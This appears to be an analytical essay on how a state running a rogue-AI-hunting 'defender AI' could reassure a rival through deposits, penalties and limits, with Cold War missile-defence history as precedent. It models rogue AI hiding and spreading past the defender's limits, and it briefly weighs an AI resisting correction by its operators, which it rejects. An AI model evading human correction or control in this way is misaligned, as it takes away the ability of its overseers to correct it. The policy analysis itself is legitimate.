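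The first is when to return the deposit. If the date is fixed, a greedy sponsor can wait until then and attack the next day. The sponsor could instead deposit something it can keep using, such as AI chips. It would house them in a country it had little control over and run its programs on them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the sponsor broke its commitment, and otherwise they could stay there indefinitely. Another solution is to return the deposit some years after the sponsor's AI reaches an agreed level, which gives the rival time to negotiate or catch up.

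The deposit must also be large enough, which is hard to ensure because of the power-shift problem. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. If the deposit is made up of chips, the sponsor could promise to keep a fixed share of its computing power abroad, such as a fifth, instead of a fixed number of chips. The deposit would then grow along with the sponsor's AI. A later government that planned to break the agreement would probably stop sending new chips first, and the host would notice.

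Finally, a powerful sponsor might take its property back by force. The host could destroy the property as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the sponsor would have to attack the host and the rival at once, which is harder. But a defender AI is built to break into computers, and the sponsor would already have remote access to the ones the host holds. The host would need a way to cut the power or wreck the chips without relying on software.

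The sponsor would also worry that the host might seize the chips under pressure from the rival. If the defender ran on them, a seizure during an outbreak would help the rogue AI. A benign sponsor would do better to keep the defender at home and send abroad chips that its companies used for ordinary business. If the host wrongly seized those chips, the sponsor would lose money but would still have its defender.

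### Automatic penalties

A host that holds a deposit may be too frightened to act when the time comes. An automatic penalty avoids this because no one has to make a fresh decision to punish. As an illustration, Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to a country's main military data centres if sensors detect that it has launched a first strike.

Their precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the United Nations lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Security Council Resolution 2231 allowed any party to the deal to report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could veto only the resolution that would keep them lifted. The sanctions returned this way in September 2025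 after a complaint by Britain, France and Germany, although Russia and China disputed the procedure's validity.

Snapback restrained Iran, the weaker side. Iran also needed assurance that the benefits would last if it complied, but the deal had no comparable automatic penalty for the United States, which left it in 2018 under a new president. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) explains that the political scientist Reid Pauly uses the Iranian negotiations as a case study of such assurances. Pauly argues that a state making demands must convince its target that its threats are conditional. With a defender AI, the penalty would have to fall on the sponsor, the stronger side. For example, the rival might file a complaint, and the sponsor would lose its deposit unless a panel of neutral states voted within a month to stop the transfer.

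Any automatic penalty can be triggered by mistake, and a larger forfeit makes such a mistake more harmful to the sponsor. In the earlier case, where AI has raised the gain from exploitation to 40, the forfeit must be about 80. If there is a 5% chance of losing it through a false alarm, a benign sponsor expects to lose 4 and accepts, because the rival's tolerance is worth 5. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose 8 and refuses. With the original forfeit of 8, its expected loss at the same 10% chance would have been only 0.8.

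False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a sponsor that may lose its deposit even when it behaves well has less reason to behave well. With this effect included, a 5% error rate requires a forfeit of about 89, which raises the benign sponsor's expected loss to 4.4. If better detection meant that misuse was punished nine times in ten instead of half the time, a forfeit of about 47 would be enough, and the expected loss would fall to 2.4. A benign sponsor might also accept more false alarms if stronger rogue AI made the rival's tolerance more valuable to it. The arrangement runs into difficulty when the gains from exploiting the rival grow faster than the gains from being at peace with it.

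A hostile rival could cause a false alarm deliberately, by faking an intrusion to get the sponsor penalized. A rogue AI would have even more reason to do this if the penalty shut down the defender, and it might already control the computers that supplied the evidence. This is a strong argument for a penalty that takes money or computing power from the sponsor and leaves the defender running. The designers could also lock the forfeited property for a few months instead of destroying it, so that an investigation could correct a mistake. Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should be able to halt a penalty once it has begun. If no one could, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a sponsor strong enough to dominate its rival might be able to force whoever held that power to use it.

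### When the sponsor replaces the defender

All these commitments have to hold after the sponsor replaces the defender. The sponsor will need new versions as rogue AI improves, and a pledge about one model may not cover the next. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem.

If each new version has a 95% chance of keeping the limits the sponsor promised, the chance that at least one version has dropped them is 19% after four replacements and 23% after five. In an earlier example, the rival could accept a 20% risk that a benign sponsor would turn greedy. If the rival applied the same threshold here and the sponsor issued two versions a year, the risk would become unacceptable after two and a half years.

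One proposed remedy is to have each system refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same limits. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could do this reliably, since developers struggle to control the behaviour of even a single system. It would also be dangerous, because engineers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this remedy would deliberately make some corrections impossible. A defender that resisted its own operators would be a step closer to being a rogue AI.

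Binding the sponsor is safer than binding the model. A law could cover any system that enters foreign computers without permission, and the sponsor could forfeit a deposit if any of its systems broke the rules. The agreement could also treat secretly building an unrestricted defender as a breach in itself, if the rival had a way to discover it. Even then, the sponsor would keep what the old defender had learned. A system that searches the world's software for places where rogue AI might hide will also find unrepaired weaknesses, and human hackers could exploit them long after the sponsor had switched the defender off. The commitment would have to cover that knowledge too, perhaps by requiring the sponsor to report each weakness to the software's makers within a fixed time.

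## Which limits on the defender would reassure a rival and still leave it useful against rogue AI?

Deposits and penalties give the sponsor a reason to behave well, but they leave its defender able to do everything the rival fears. The sponsor could also make the defender less dangerous by giving up an ability, or the freedom to use one, that a greedy sponsor would miss more than a benign one would. A state that does this without waiting for a concession in return practises unilateral restraint.

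### Choosing a defensive form of power

Glaser and Kydd both argue that a state can reveal its motives by the kind of power it builds. A state that wants only security can do without the means to attack, which a greedy state needs to get what it wants. In GW Research (2011), a university magazine, Glaser added that a state can show it is not greedy by matching its rival's restraint when it would otherwise have built up its arms.

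This works only if the rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and if the defensive ones protect well enough by comparison that a peaceful state can rely on them. Yoder notes that the leading weapons of an era often fail the first condition.

Glaser was fairly hopeful about the United States and China, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons make both countries easy to defend. Nuclear weapons may still deter the worst uses of a defender AI, but an ocean doesn't slow software. The sponsor would have to make up for that with rules about where the defender may operate.

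The political scientist Evan Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence is much easier than attack, every state chooses defensive forces, so a peaceful one has to make large concessions to stand out. He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a broad defender, which can break into any computer, gives its sponsor protection worth 5 and lets a greedy sponsor take another 4 from the rival. A narrow defender gives protection only. Leaving aside how the rival will react, each sponsor picks whichever is worth more to it:

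| Protection from the narrow defender | Benign sponsor | Greedy sponsor | What the choice tells the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Broad (5 against 3) | Broad (9 against 3) | Nothing |
| 6 | Narrow (6 against 5) | Broad (9 against 6) | The sponsor's type |
| 10 | Narrow (10 against 5) | Narrow (10 against 9) | Nothing |

Even in the last row, a sponsor that could take 40 from the rival would choose the broad defender. This is Yoder's point that when defensive weapons are the more efficient kind, only the greediest states reveal their greed by refusing them.

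A system that detects rogue AI but cannot remove it probably belongs in the top row. Most sponsors will therefore want a broad defender, and the practical question is how to limit it.

### A limit can reassure without revealing anything

In the running example, the rival's tolerance of the defender gives any sponsor protection worth 5, and gives a greedy sponsor another 4 from exploiting the rival. Suppose a limit on the defender reduces the protection to 4 and the gain from exploitation to 1. A benign sponsor still gets 4 and a greedy one 5, so both accept the limit if the rival will not tolerate the defender without it. Because both accept, the rival can't tell from acceptance which type it faces.

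The rival is still much safer. If its loss from wrongly tolerating a greedy sponsor shrinks in proportion to that sponsor's gain, the loss drops from 8 to 2. The confidence it needs that the sponsor isn't greedy before it tolerates the defender then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, as it did when a grant improved the rival's own defences.

A rival that thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the sponsor is benign would oppose the unlimited defender but can tolerate the limited one without changing its mind about the sponsor. To win over the same rival without a limit, the sponsor would need a signal that benign sponsors are at least 2.7 times as likely to send as greedy ones.

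#### When would a greedy sponsor refuse?

In the example, a sponsor gets nothing if the rival resists, but in practice sabotage and blocked networks might only reduce the defender's value. Suppose resistance leaves either type of sponsor with 60% of the value of an unlimited defender. A benign sponsor would then get 3 by refusing the limit and 4 by accepting it, so it would accept. A greedy sponsor would get 5.4 by refusing and 5 by accepting, so it would refuse and reveal that it is greedy.

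The limit separates the two types of sponsor only if resistance leaves the sponsor with between 56% and 80% of the defender's value. Below that range both types accept the limit, and above it both refuse. The greedy sponsor must prefer having an unlimited defender and a fight to having a limited defender and peace. Patell and Guest require a similar preference for a penalty to separate the types.

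A greedy sponsor is more likely to refuse the limit when the defender is more powerful. If exploitation were worth 40 and the limit left a quarter of that, the sponsor would refuse whenever resistance left it more than 31% of the defender's value. By contrast, a greedy sponsor becomes more willing to make gifts as its prospects improve. But a more powerful defender also puts more at stake for the rival. If the rival's possible loss grew tenfold too, the limit would lower the rival's threshold only from 0.98 to 0.91, so the rival would still need strong evidence that the sponsor was benign.

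A greedy sponsor will also accept a limit that it expects to escape. In the case where resistance leaves 60%, it switches from refusing the limit to accepting it once its chance of secretly removing the limit exceeds one in ten. If the rival thinks the limit has an even chance of holding, its expected loss from trusting a greedy sponsor rises from 2 to 5, and its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71. A limit that nobody can check is therefore worth much less to the rival, even if the sponsor keeps to it.

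### Five possible limits

Patell and Guest distinguish between restricting what an AI system can do and restricting what it will do when its operator asks. Removing an ability is more convincing, but dangerous abilities may emerge as AI improves in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them. A hunter/killer AI needs its most dangerous ability, breaking into computers, so most limits on it would have to restrict how the sponsor uses that ability.

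Nobody has measured what such limits would cost the sponsor of a defender AI. This comparison rests on what each type of sponsor would want the defender for:

| Limit | Cost to a benign sponsor | Cost to a greedy sponsor | What the rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering foreign networks only by invitation | Delay, and no entry where the owner refuses | Most secret access | The uninvited entries it detects |
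| Disclosing software flaws | Fewer ways into infected computers | Fewer ways into the rival's computers | The disclosed flaws, but not any that the sponsor keeps back |
| Staying out of certain places | Rogue AI can hide there | The best targets, if the limit covers them | Any traces the defender leaves there |
| Capping the defender's scale | A weaker response to a large outbreak | Attacks on many systems at once | Large data centres, but not what runs in them |
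| Giving the rival the same defensive tools | Rogue AI may get hold of the tools, and the rival may misuse them | A rival that is harder to attack | The tools themselves |

#### Invitations

An invitation rule makes offence and defence easier to tell apart. If the sponsor has promised that its defender will enter only by invitation, any uninvited entry is a breach, even if the defender was chasing a rogue AI.

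The rule can protect the rival even if some breaches go unnoticed. Suppose the rival detects one uninvited entry in five and can trace it to the sponsor. A greedy sponsor that has to enter ten networks then has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, while one that needs to enter only a single network has a 20% chance. The rule therefore protects the rival better against widespread spying than against one well-chosen attack.

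A benign sponsor gives up little in countries that respond quickly. It may even gain, because an owner who invites the defender in can supply passwords and explain how the network is built. It loses more where the owner doesn't know about the infection, or where a government would rather hide an outbreak than let a foreign system see its computers.

#### Software flaws

Disclosure is the only one of the five limits that permanently removes an ability. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, neither the defender nor the sponsor's human hackers can use it to break in. Rogue AI can't either, so a benign sponsor recovers some of what it gives up.

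The defender needs software flaws to enter an infected computer whose owner won't cooperate. If it enters mostly by invitation, it needs fewer of them, so a sponsor that accepts an invitation rule can also disclose more of the flaws it knows about. A sponsor that promised to wait for invitations but insisted on keeping a large stock of flaws would need to explain why.

A greedy sponsor could disclose a thousand minor flaws and keep the ten most useful. The rival can make a rough check by searching for flaws itself and counting how many the sponsor had already disclosed. Suppose the rival's engineers find 50 flaws in office software and 50 in the software that runs its power grid, and the sponsor had disclosed 40 of the first group but only 5 of the second. The sponsor may be withholding flaws in the power grid software, or its defender may have searched there less. The rival could ask for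 an explanation and see whether the gap closes.

#### Places the defender may not go

Patell and Guest think geographic limits may be easier to agree on than a general ban on striking first, and that a system bound by them may be harder to fool. Their example is a nuclear missile that disables itself if it crosses into an adversary's airspace. The missile has to determine only its location, not whether a war has begun or who started it.

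The question is harder for software. A program on a rented server may not be able to tell which country it is in, because network addresses can be misleading and cloud companies move work between data centres. The rival could instead give the sponsor a list of the networks it wants left alone. But the list would show a greedy sponsor which networks matter most, and a rogue AI that obtained it would know where to hide.

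How much the limit hurts each type of sponsor depends on which systems it puts off-limits. If the defender must stay out of the rival's whole territory, the benign sponsor may lose a large part of its protection. If the defender must stay out only of systems such as missile controls, which rogue AI would have trouble entering and the rival watches closely, the benign sponsor loses little and the greedy one loses some of its most valuable targets. The rival still has to judge how much harm the defender could do elsewhere, since an attack on its banks or hospitals could also be devastating.

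#### Scale

A sponsor could promise to cap the number of copies of its defender it runs, or the total computing power the defender uses. This would make a sudden attack on a rival's whole economy harder. It would do much less to prevent spying or sabotage of a single site, which might need only a few copies.

A cap is also easy to break. A sponsor with a million AI chips that limits its defender to 10,000 could quickly reassign the rest. The rival would need to know what all of those chips were doing. Patell and Guest expect it would also have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres. A defender that copies itself onto other people's machines, as Vermeer's digital vermin would, could exceed the cap without using any of its sponsor's chips.

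#### Shared tools

Sharing the defender's tools goes further than paying for the rival's security, because the rival also learns what the sponsor's own system can do. The engineer Eric Drexler considered a similar policy in *Engines of Creation*, his 1980s book about molecular machines, asking whether the Western democracies and the Soviet bloc could develop advanced AI and nanotechnology together.

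Drexler thought this might be no harder to negotiate than arms control. The two sides would share a goal, and their engineers already had a common language in mathematics and diagrams. The two sides had also managed a joint space mission in the 1970s. But he concluded that equal strength would not keep them safe, because a frightened side could remove the threat from the other by striking first.

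If a sponsor gave its rival a complete hunter/killer AI, it would create the same situation. It would do better to share the part that detects rogue AI and keep the part that breaks into computers. With a good detector, the rival could clean up its own networks and check whether the defender had a reason to enter them. A greedy sponsor would lose easy targets and could no longer use rogue AI as an excuse to break in. The rival would need to be able to inspect the detector for hidden access or build its own from the sponsor's description. Either would increase the risk that rogue AI got hold of the design and learned how to avoid detection.

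### Weapons that cannot strike first

Drexler had a problem much like that of a defender's sponsor. He wanted protection from hostile states and from accidents, including the escape of tiny machines that could copy themselves until they destroyed the natural world. His own solution was the "active shield", an automated system that protects without threatening anyone.

Drexler's simplest example was a missile defence in space. The system would detect the launch of a thousand missiles, treat this as an attempted first strike, and try to shoot them down. If it fired only at such massive launches, its owner could not use it to attack or to stop others from reaching space. Drexler suggested making it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's and taking it out of the generals' daily control, so that it would protect both sides as a sea or a mountain range once did. Other countries could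 inspect its main designs, components and production steps. He thought this need not give away all the technology, because inspectors can learn what a system does without learning how to make one.

Patell and Guest take up this idea as a way for the United States to show restraint with weapons that AI helped design. They see some precedent in permissive action links, though those stop unauthorised individuals from using a nuclear weapon and do not restrain the state that owns it. They also argue that a shield need not be perfect, because a rival would have less to fear if any first strike the sponsor attempted with it would probably fail.

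A defender built as an active shield would enter a foreign computer only after confirming that it held a rogue AI. Patell and Guest set three requirements for active shields, and such a defender would struggle to meet any of them:

- **Rivals must be confident that the system really is a shield.** They need to know that the sponsor has not removed the constraint and is not building a replacement without it. This is harder with software than with missiles, because a sponsor can copy the system in secret and alter the copy.
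- **Shields must make up enough of the sponsor's arsenal.** If the sponsor's human hackers and other tools could do three quarters of the damage that an unlimited defender could, even a perfect shield would remove only the last quarter.
- **Neither side may be able to deceive the shield.** The sponsor might trick it into acting when it should not, and an adversary might trick it into holding back.

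Deception is probably the worst of these problems for a defender AI. A sponsor that hunts rogue AI will have captured samples of it, and could plant one in a rival's network for the defender to find. Even a perfect detector would not stop a greedy sponsor from doing this. Rogue AI, meanwhile, will try to look like ordinary software. Patell and Guest add that each side has an incentive to argue for conditions that it privately knows how to fake, which makes it harder to agree on the rules.

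Honest mistakes would also be common. A launch of a thousand missiles is rare and easy to detect, but a rogue AI may occupy a few machines among millions. Suppose the defender examines a million computers, of which 100 hold a rogue AI. It recognises 90% of the infected computers and wrongly flags one clean computer in a thousand. It would then attack 90 infected computers and about 1,000 clean ones, so roughly eleven out of every twelve attacks would be mistakes. The rival would have good reason to doubt that the defender was purely defensive.

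A sponsor could make such mistakes less harmful by limiting what the defender does after a detection. The defender might freeze the suspicious program for an hour and alert the computer's owner, and erase the program only if a detector run by the rival also flagged it. This would also make planted evidence less useful to a greedy sponsor, since the rival could investigate before permanently losing anything. An hour's freeze could still be dangerous in a hospital or a power station, so the defender would need permission to freeze programs there.

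### Rogue AI can exploit the limits

Most of the theory of restraint concerns two states. But a defender AI exists because of a third party, rogue AI, which will look for whatever the defender is not allowed to do.

A rival can check a limit on the defender only if it knows exactly what the limit is, but disclosing the limit increases the danger that rogue AI will exploit it. Rogue AI may be able to read whatever the sponsor publishes. The sponsor could instead tell the rival in confidence, but a rogue AI already in the rival's networks might still learn of the limit.

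#### Hiding places

Even a small hiding place can ruin the defence, because rogue AI can spread from it. Suppose a rogue AI is running on 1,000 computers. Each day its copies double, and the defender then erases three quarters of those it can reach. If it can reach them all, the number of copies halves each day, and after ten days only about one is left.

Suppose that 50 of the original computers are in networks that the defender has promised not to enter. If nobody else removes the copies there and the networks have enough room, they will number about 51,000 after ten days. If the networks have room for only 2,000, the rogue AI fills them within six days and can keep sending out new copies. The sponsor could lose nearly all of its protection even though the limit excluded only 5% of the infected computers.

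That would also change what the rival can infer from the sponsor's response to the limit. In the example where resistance leaves a sponsor with 60% of the defender's value, a benign sponsor accepts a limit only if its protection stays above 3. If the hiding places reduced that protection to 1, the benign sponsor would refuse the limit and look greedy.

Rogue AI therefore undermines geographic limits more than the other limits, unless the rival can police the places they cover. The rival would not have to do this as well as the sponsor. If its own teams erased 60% of the copies in the protected networks each day, the original 50 would shrink to about five in ten days. Sharing the sponsor's detector might enable the rival to do this, which could make the geographic limit practical.

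#### Caps and delays

A cap on scale has a similar weakness, because the defender has to erase copies faster than the rogue AI makes them. In the example, it must remove at least half of them each day. A cap that halved the defender's strength would reduce the share it removes each day from 75% to 37.5%. The rogue AI would then grow by a quarter every day and reach about 9,300 computers in ten days. A cap at 70% of full strength would still let the defender win, though slowly. The sponsor can't know in advance how fast a future rogue AI will spread, so it can't tell which caps are safe.

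The sponsor could instead make the cap flexible. The defender might run at a low level in ordinary times and expand only when both the sponsor and the rival had entered a code. The rival could veto a sudden expansion, but the sponsor would have to trust the rival not to let an outbreak harm it by withholding the code. A group of neutral states might hold a second set of codes, so that the sponsor had another way to get approval.

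The main problem with waiting for invitations is the delay. If the number of copies of the rogue AI doubles daily, a three-day wait for permission leaves the defender with eight times as many to erase. The rival could shorten the wait with a standing invitation that lists the networks the defender may enter, what it may do there and how it must report its actions. The rival would give up less control if it could cancel the invitation at any time. It could also start with a few unimportant networks and add more later.

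Of these limits, disclosing software flaws weakens the defence against rogue AI least, because the repairs protect the computers that rogue AI would try to enter. The danger is greatest after a flaw is announced and before the repair is installed, when rogue AI can use the announcement as a guide. The sponsor can reduce this danger by telling the software's makers privately and publishing the details later. The rival would then have to wait for proof that the sponsor had disclosed the flaw, but in the meantime the sponsor could lodge a sealed, dated copy of the disclosure with a neutral body.

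#### If the rival does not answer

An invitation rule also has to specify what happens if the rival falls silent. During a severe outbreak, rogue AI might have cut the rival's communications or taken over the office that issues invitations. If silence counts as refusal, rogue AI can keep the defender out by blocking the rival's messages. But treating silence as consent would let a greedy sponsor block those messages and then send in its defender. Patell and Guest note that jamming a signal may be easier than forging one, so both dangers are serious.

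The two governments could choose a different rule for each kind of network. On rented civilian servers, six hours of silence from the rival might count as consent to freeze suspicious programs, because rogue AI could find a lot of computing power there and the rival has less to lose from an intrusion. On military and energy networks, silence would always count as refusal, so the rival would need enough people and equipment ready to clear rogue AI from those networks without the defender.

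## What happened when states built missile defences that rivals feared?

No government has yet had to reassure a rival about a defender AI. The closest historical case is missile defence, which the United States argued over for about forty years, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. The side building a system called it protection, while its rival saw it as cover for a first strike.

The second reading makes sense if one counts the warheads that would survive a first strike. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because it can retaliate. If an enemy destroys most of its missiles in a first strike, the enemy's defence might stop the few that remain, even if it is far too small to stop a full attack. Suppose a state has 1,500 warheads and its enemy has 10 interceptors that never miss. The enemy could block all retaliation only if its first strike had destroyed more than 99% of the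 warheads. With 100 interceptors, destroying about 93% would be enough. American officials usually argued from the size of the system they planned to build, and Russian officials from the size it might reach.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the two governments dealt with this fear by agreeing to stay almost undefended. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each could protect its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form a regional defence, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to keep only one site each. Each country had to place new early warning radars on its borders, facing outwards. Each checked the other's compliance by satellite, and according to the Arms Control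 Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty was the first to forbid interference with such checks.

The treaty would have denied an aggressor the shield it needed against retaliation. A peaceful state also went without protection, but *Foundation for the Future*, a book from the end of the Cold War, argues that limits on defences made cuts in offensive weapons possible, because each side's missiles had less to overcome. Both types of state could accept that bargain, so accepting it didn't reveal a state's intentions, but the limits still reassured its rival.

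The Soviet Union broke the treaty anyway. It built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose antenna faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials told the Americans that the station tracked objects in space, which the Americans disputed. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. The Soviet public heard this only in 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the station was the size of the Egyptian pyramids and had openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). The Americans could argue for years that the radar broke the treaty without knowing its purpose, because the rule concerned where it stood and which way it faced.

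The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lawfully. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001. The documents in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001) show that his stated reason was unrelated to Russian conduct. He argued that the greatest threats to both countries now came from terrorists and "rogue states" that might acquire missiles, and that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against them.

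President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to get through missile defences. He also proposed cutting each side's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads, close to the range of 1,700 to 2,200 that Bush had announced. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, took this as proof that there would be no arms race. General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the Russian General Staff, warned that the withdrawal could start one. Putin's calm depended more on the strength of Russia's missiles than on American assurances, so a better American defence could end it.

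The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, for three decades. It ended when the United States decided that the defences it permitted were no longer enough against a threat from third parties. The sponsor of a defender AI could likewise decide that any limit it accepted while rogue AI was weak no longer allows an adequate defence.

### Reagan's offer to share the Strategic Defense Initiative

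President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, in March 1983. He met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, in Iceland, in October 1986. According to the American record of the first afternoon, in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan restated Gorbachev's concern that the United States might strike first and use its defences to prevent retaliation. He replied that the United States could not do this and did not aim to. He then proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defences. The defences would remain as insurance against cheating and against a "madman" with a few missiles.

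Giving the Soviets a working shield would have been strong evidence of good intent, because a greedy United States would have lost the advantage it wanted from SDI, while a benign one would have lost much less. Reagan made a similar argument the next morning, saying that the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. But no shield existed in 1986. The United States would have given up nothing until the research succeeded, and a greedy government would then have had a strong reason to keep the shield to itself. A treaty would have added a penalty for refusing to share, but that penalty would have been subject to the power-shift problem.

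Gorbachev judged the offer by what the United States already shared. He told Reagan that the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so giving away its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

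Gorbachev's question about milk factories is a useful test of any promise to share something valuable later. If a sponsor promises its rival a finished defender but will not sell it ordinary security software now, the rival has good reason to doubt the promise. The test can be unfair to a benign sponsor, which may have withheld the software for an unrelated reason. Gorbachev's last remark raised a different doubt, about whether Reagan could keep his promise. Even if Reagan was sincere, other people were building the system, and a later president would probably decide what to do with it.

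Reagan also pointed to his country's record. After the Second World War, he said, the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could have dictated to the whole world, but it had offered to place them under international control. This is the closest historical evidence we have of how a state behaves when it holds a decisive advantage. Gorbachev moved on to his next question. When Reagan returned to the subject the next day, he added that the Soviet Union had rejected such offers and later put missiles in Cuba, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Gorbachev answered by recalling Reagan's "evil empire" speech, so each man chose the parts of the past that supported what he already believed.

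#### What Gorbachev wanted instead

Gorbachev asked both sides to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine SDI work to laboratories for that period. He argued that while both countries were destroying missiles, each had to be certain that the other was not acting behind its back. The laboratory rule would have barred a greedy United States from the outdoor tests it needed to turn research into a weapon, and the Soviet Union would have had some chance of detecting any large test that broke the rule. It would also have set back a benign United States's progress towards a defence by years. Reagan asked why the world should live under the nuclear threat for another ten years.

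The Soviet record of the last session, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), shows that the Americans offered to stay in the treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing" it permitted. Even officials in Washington disagreed about how much that allowed, and the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* covers their dispute over "narrow" and "broad" readings of the treaty. A Soviet leader could reasonably expect the Americans to choose the broad one. The talks broke down over the limits on SDI research.

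Fear of a first strike may not have been Gorbachev's main reason for refusing. He told Reagan that SDI did not concern the Soviet Union militarily, because it would respond with different and cheaper means. He said his difficulty was persuading his own people and allies to accept missile cuts while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. He may have been bluffing, but if he meant it, a more convincing promise to share SDI would not have won him over, because he needed something he could defend at home. Reagan faced a similar constraint, having promised the American people that he would pursue SDI.

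Arms control continued after the failure. According to War on the Rocks, the two sides reached a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and agreed that month on a basic formula for the 1991 treaty on strategic arms. Gorbachev later cut Soviet forces without waiting for the Americans to do the same.

### The European missile shield

In 2007 the Bush administration planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles that it expected Iran to build. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, repeatedly pointed out that ten interceptors could not protect the United States from Russian retaliation in any likely war.

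Baluyevskiy (2007), then chief of the Russian General Staff, set out the Russian case in a newspaper article that May. He called Iran a pretext, arguing that the Iranian nuclear missiles the system was meant to stop did not exist and that Turkey, which borders Iran, would have been a better place to intercept them. He worried more that Washington could enlarge the system whenever it liked and later put better interceptors, or even offensive missiles, in the Polish silos. As evidence against the United States, he cited its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which Putin had called harmless in 2001, and what he regarded as broken promises about NATO's expansion.

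#### Offers of transparency

Gates and Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, took new proposals to Moscow in October 2007. Their remarks, in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia 2+2 meeting, October 12, 2007* (2007), include an offer to let each country station people at the other's missile defence sites. Gates accepted that Russia might fear what the sites could do years later and offered to work on assurances. The Americans also suggested that they might not switch the system on until there was clear evidence of an Iranian threat.

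A greedy United States could have accepted observers and given up very little, because they could have watched it enlarge the system but could not have stopped it. Baluyevskiy had already mocked such offers by comparing the Americans to neighbours who mine your house in case terrorists come out of it, invite you to watch them arm the explosives, and keep the detonator. He had a point, but observers would still have given Russia useful warning. It could have improved its own missiles during the years the United States needed to build new silos.

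A delay in switching the system on could have been more informative if Russia had had a say in deciding when the threat had arrived. The Americans agreed to compare the two countries' criteria for a threat but insisted on making the decision themselves. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, asked them to freeze work on the sites while experts studied the question, but the Americans refused.

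The Americans then offered less when they put the proposal in writing. The Arms Control Association's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* reports that Lavrov complained in December of a "serious rollback". He said the Americans had dropped the idea of leaving the silos empty until a threat appeared and no longer accepted a permanent Russian presence at the sites. An American official replied that the Russians had read too much into what Gates and Rice had said, and that any Russian presence had always depended on Polish and Czech consent. Both accounts could be honest, but the Americans would have had less to take back if they had first settled the terms with the Poles and Czechs.

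Russia also offered the use of a radar at Gabala in Azerbaijan. Gates thought the radar could give useful early warning but could not guide an interceptor to its target. Lavrov expected an honest study of the threat to show that the European sites were unnecessary, so joint work on the radar could not settle whether to build them.

#### The redesign and the demand for guarantees

In September 2009, President Barack Obama replaced the plan with one that relied on smaller interceptors, at first on ships and later in Romania and Poland. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, later said Russia had welcomed the change and that it had opened the way to New START, the 2010 treaty on nuclear arms. This was the most successful step in the dispute, but it revealed little about American intentions, because Obama had justified it by the nature of the threat and the cost and reliability of the technology.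 A greedy president could have found those reasons just as good.

The good effect faded as the Russians studied the new plan. The Missile Defense Agency, which builds these systems for the Pentagon, intended to deploy it in four phases. The third would bring interceptors to Poland by 2018. The fourth, due around 2020, would add a faster interceptor, the SM-3 IIB, which could stop some intercontinental missiles. Baluyevskiy had only guessed that the system would grow, but the Americans had since published a timetable for expanding it.

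Medvedev warned in November 2011, in the Kremlin's *Statement on the situation with NATO countries missile defense system in Europe*, that the programme could weaken Russia's deterrent within six to eight years. NATO had turned down his proposal for a joint system in which each country would guard its own sector. He now wanted a legal commitment that NATO's system was not directed against Russia. It had to set out military and technical criteria by which Russia could judge NATO's actions, rather than make a promise.

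That condition made a large difference. A greedy United States could have made a bare pledge not to aim the system at Russia and lost nothing until it broke the pledge. Russia also sought limits on the number, location and speed of the interceptors. These would have constrained a greedy government, because an interceptor that is too slow cannot catch an intercontinental missile, whatever its owner intends. But the same limits might have left a benign United States exposed if Iran had later built intercontinental missiles.

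The Americans refused even the pledge. According to OSW (2011), a research centre in Warsaw, they were ready to give a political statement at most. Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, described the Russians as "quite hung up" on getting the pledge in legal form, in remarks reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2011). He and his colleagues said that Russia was not one of the main threats to the United States or NATO. This was probably true, but it concerned present intentions, and Medvedev had asked what the system would be capable of in 2018.

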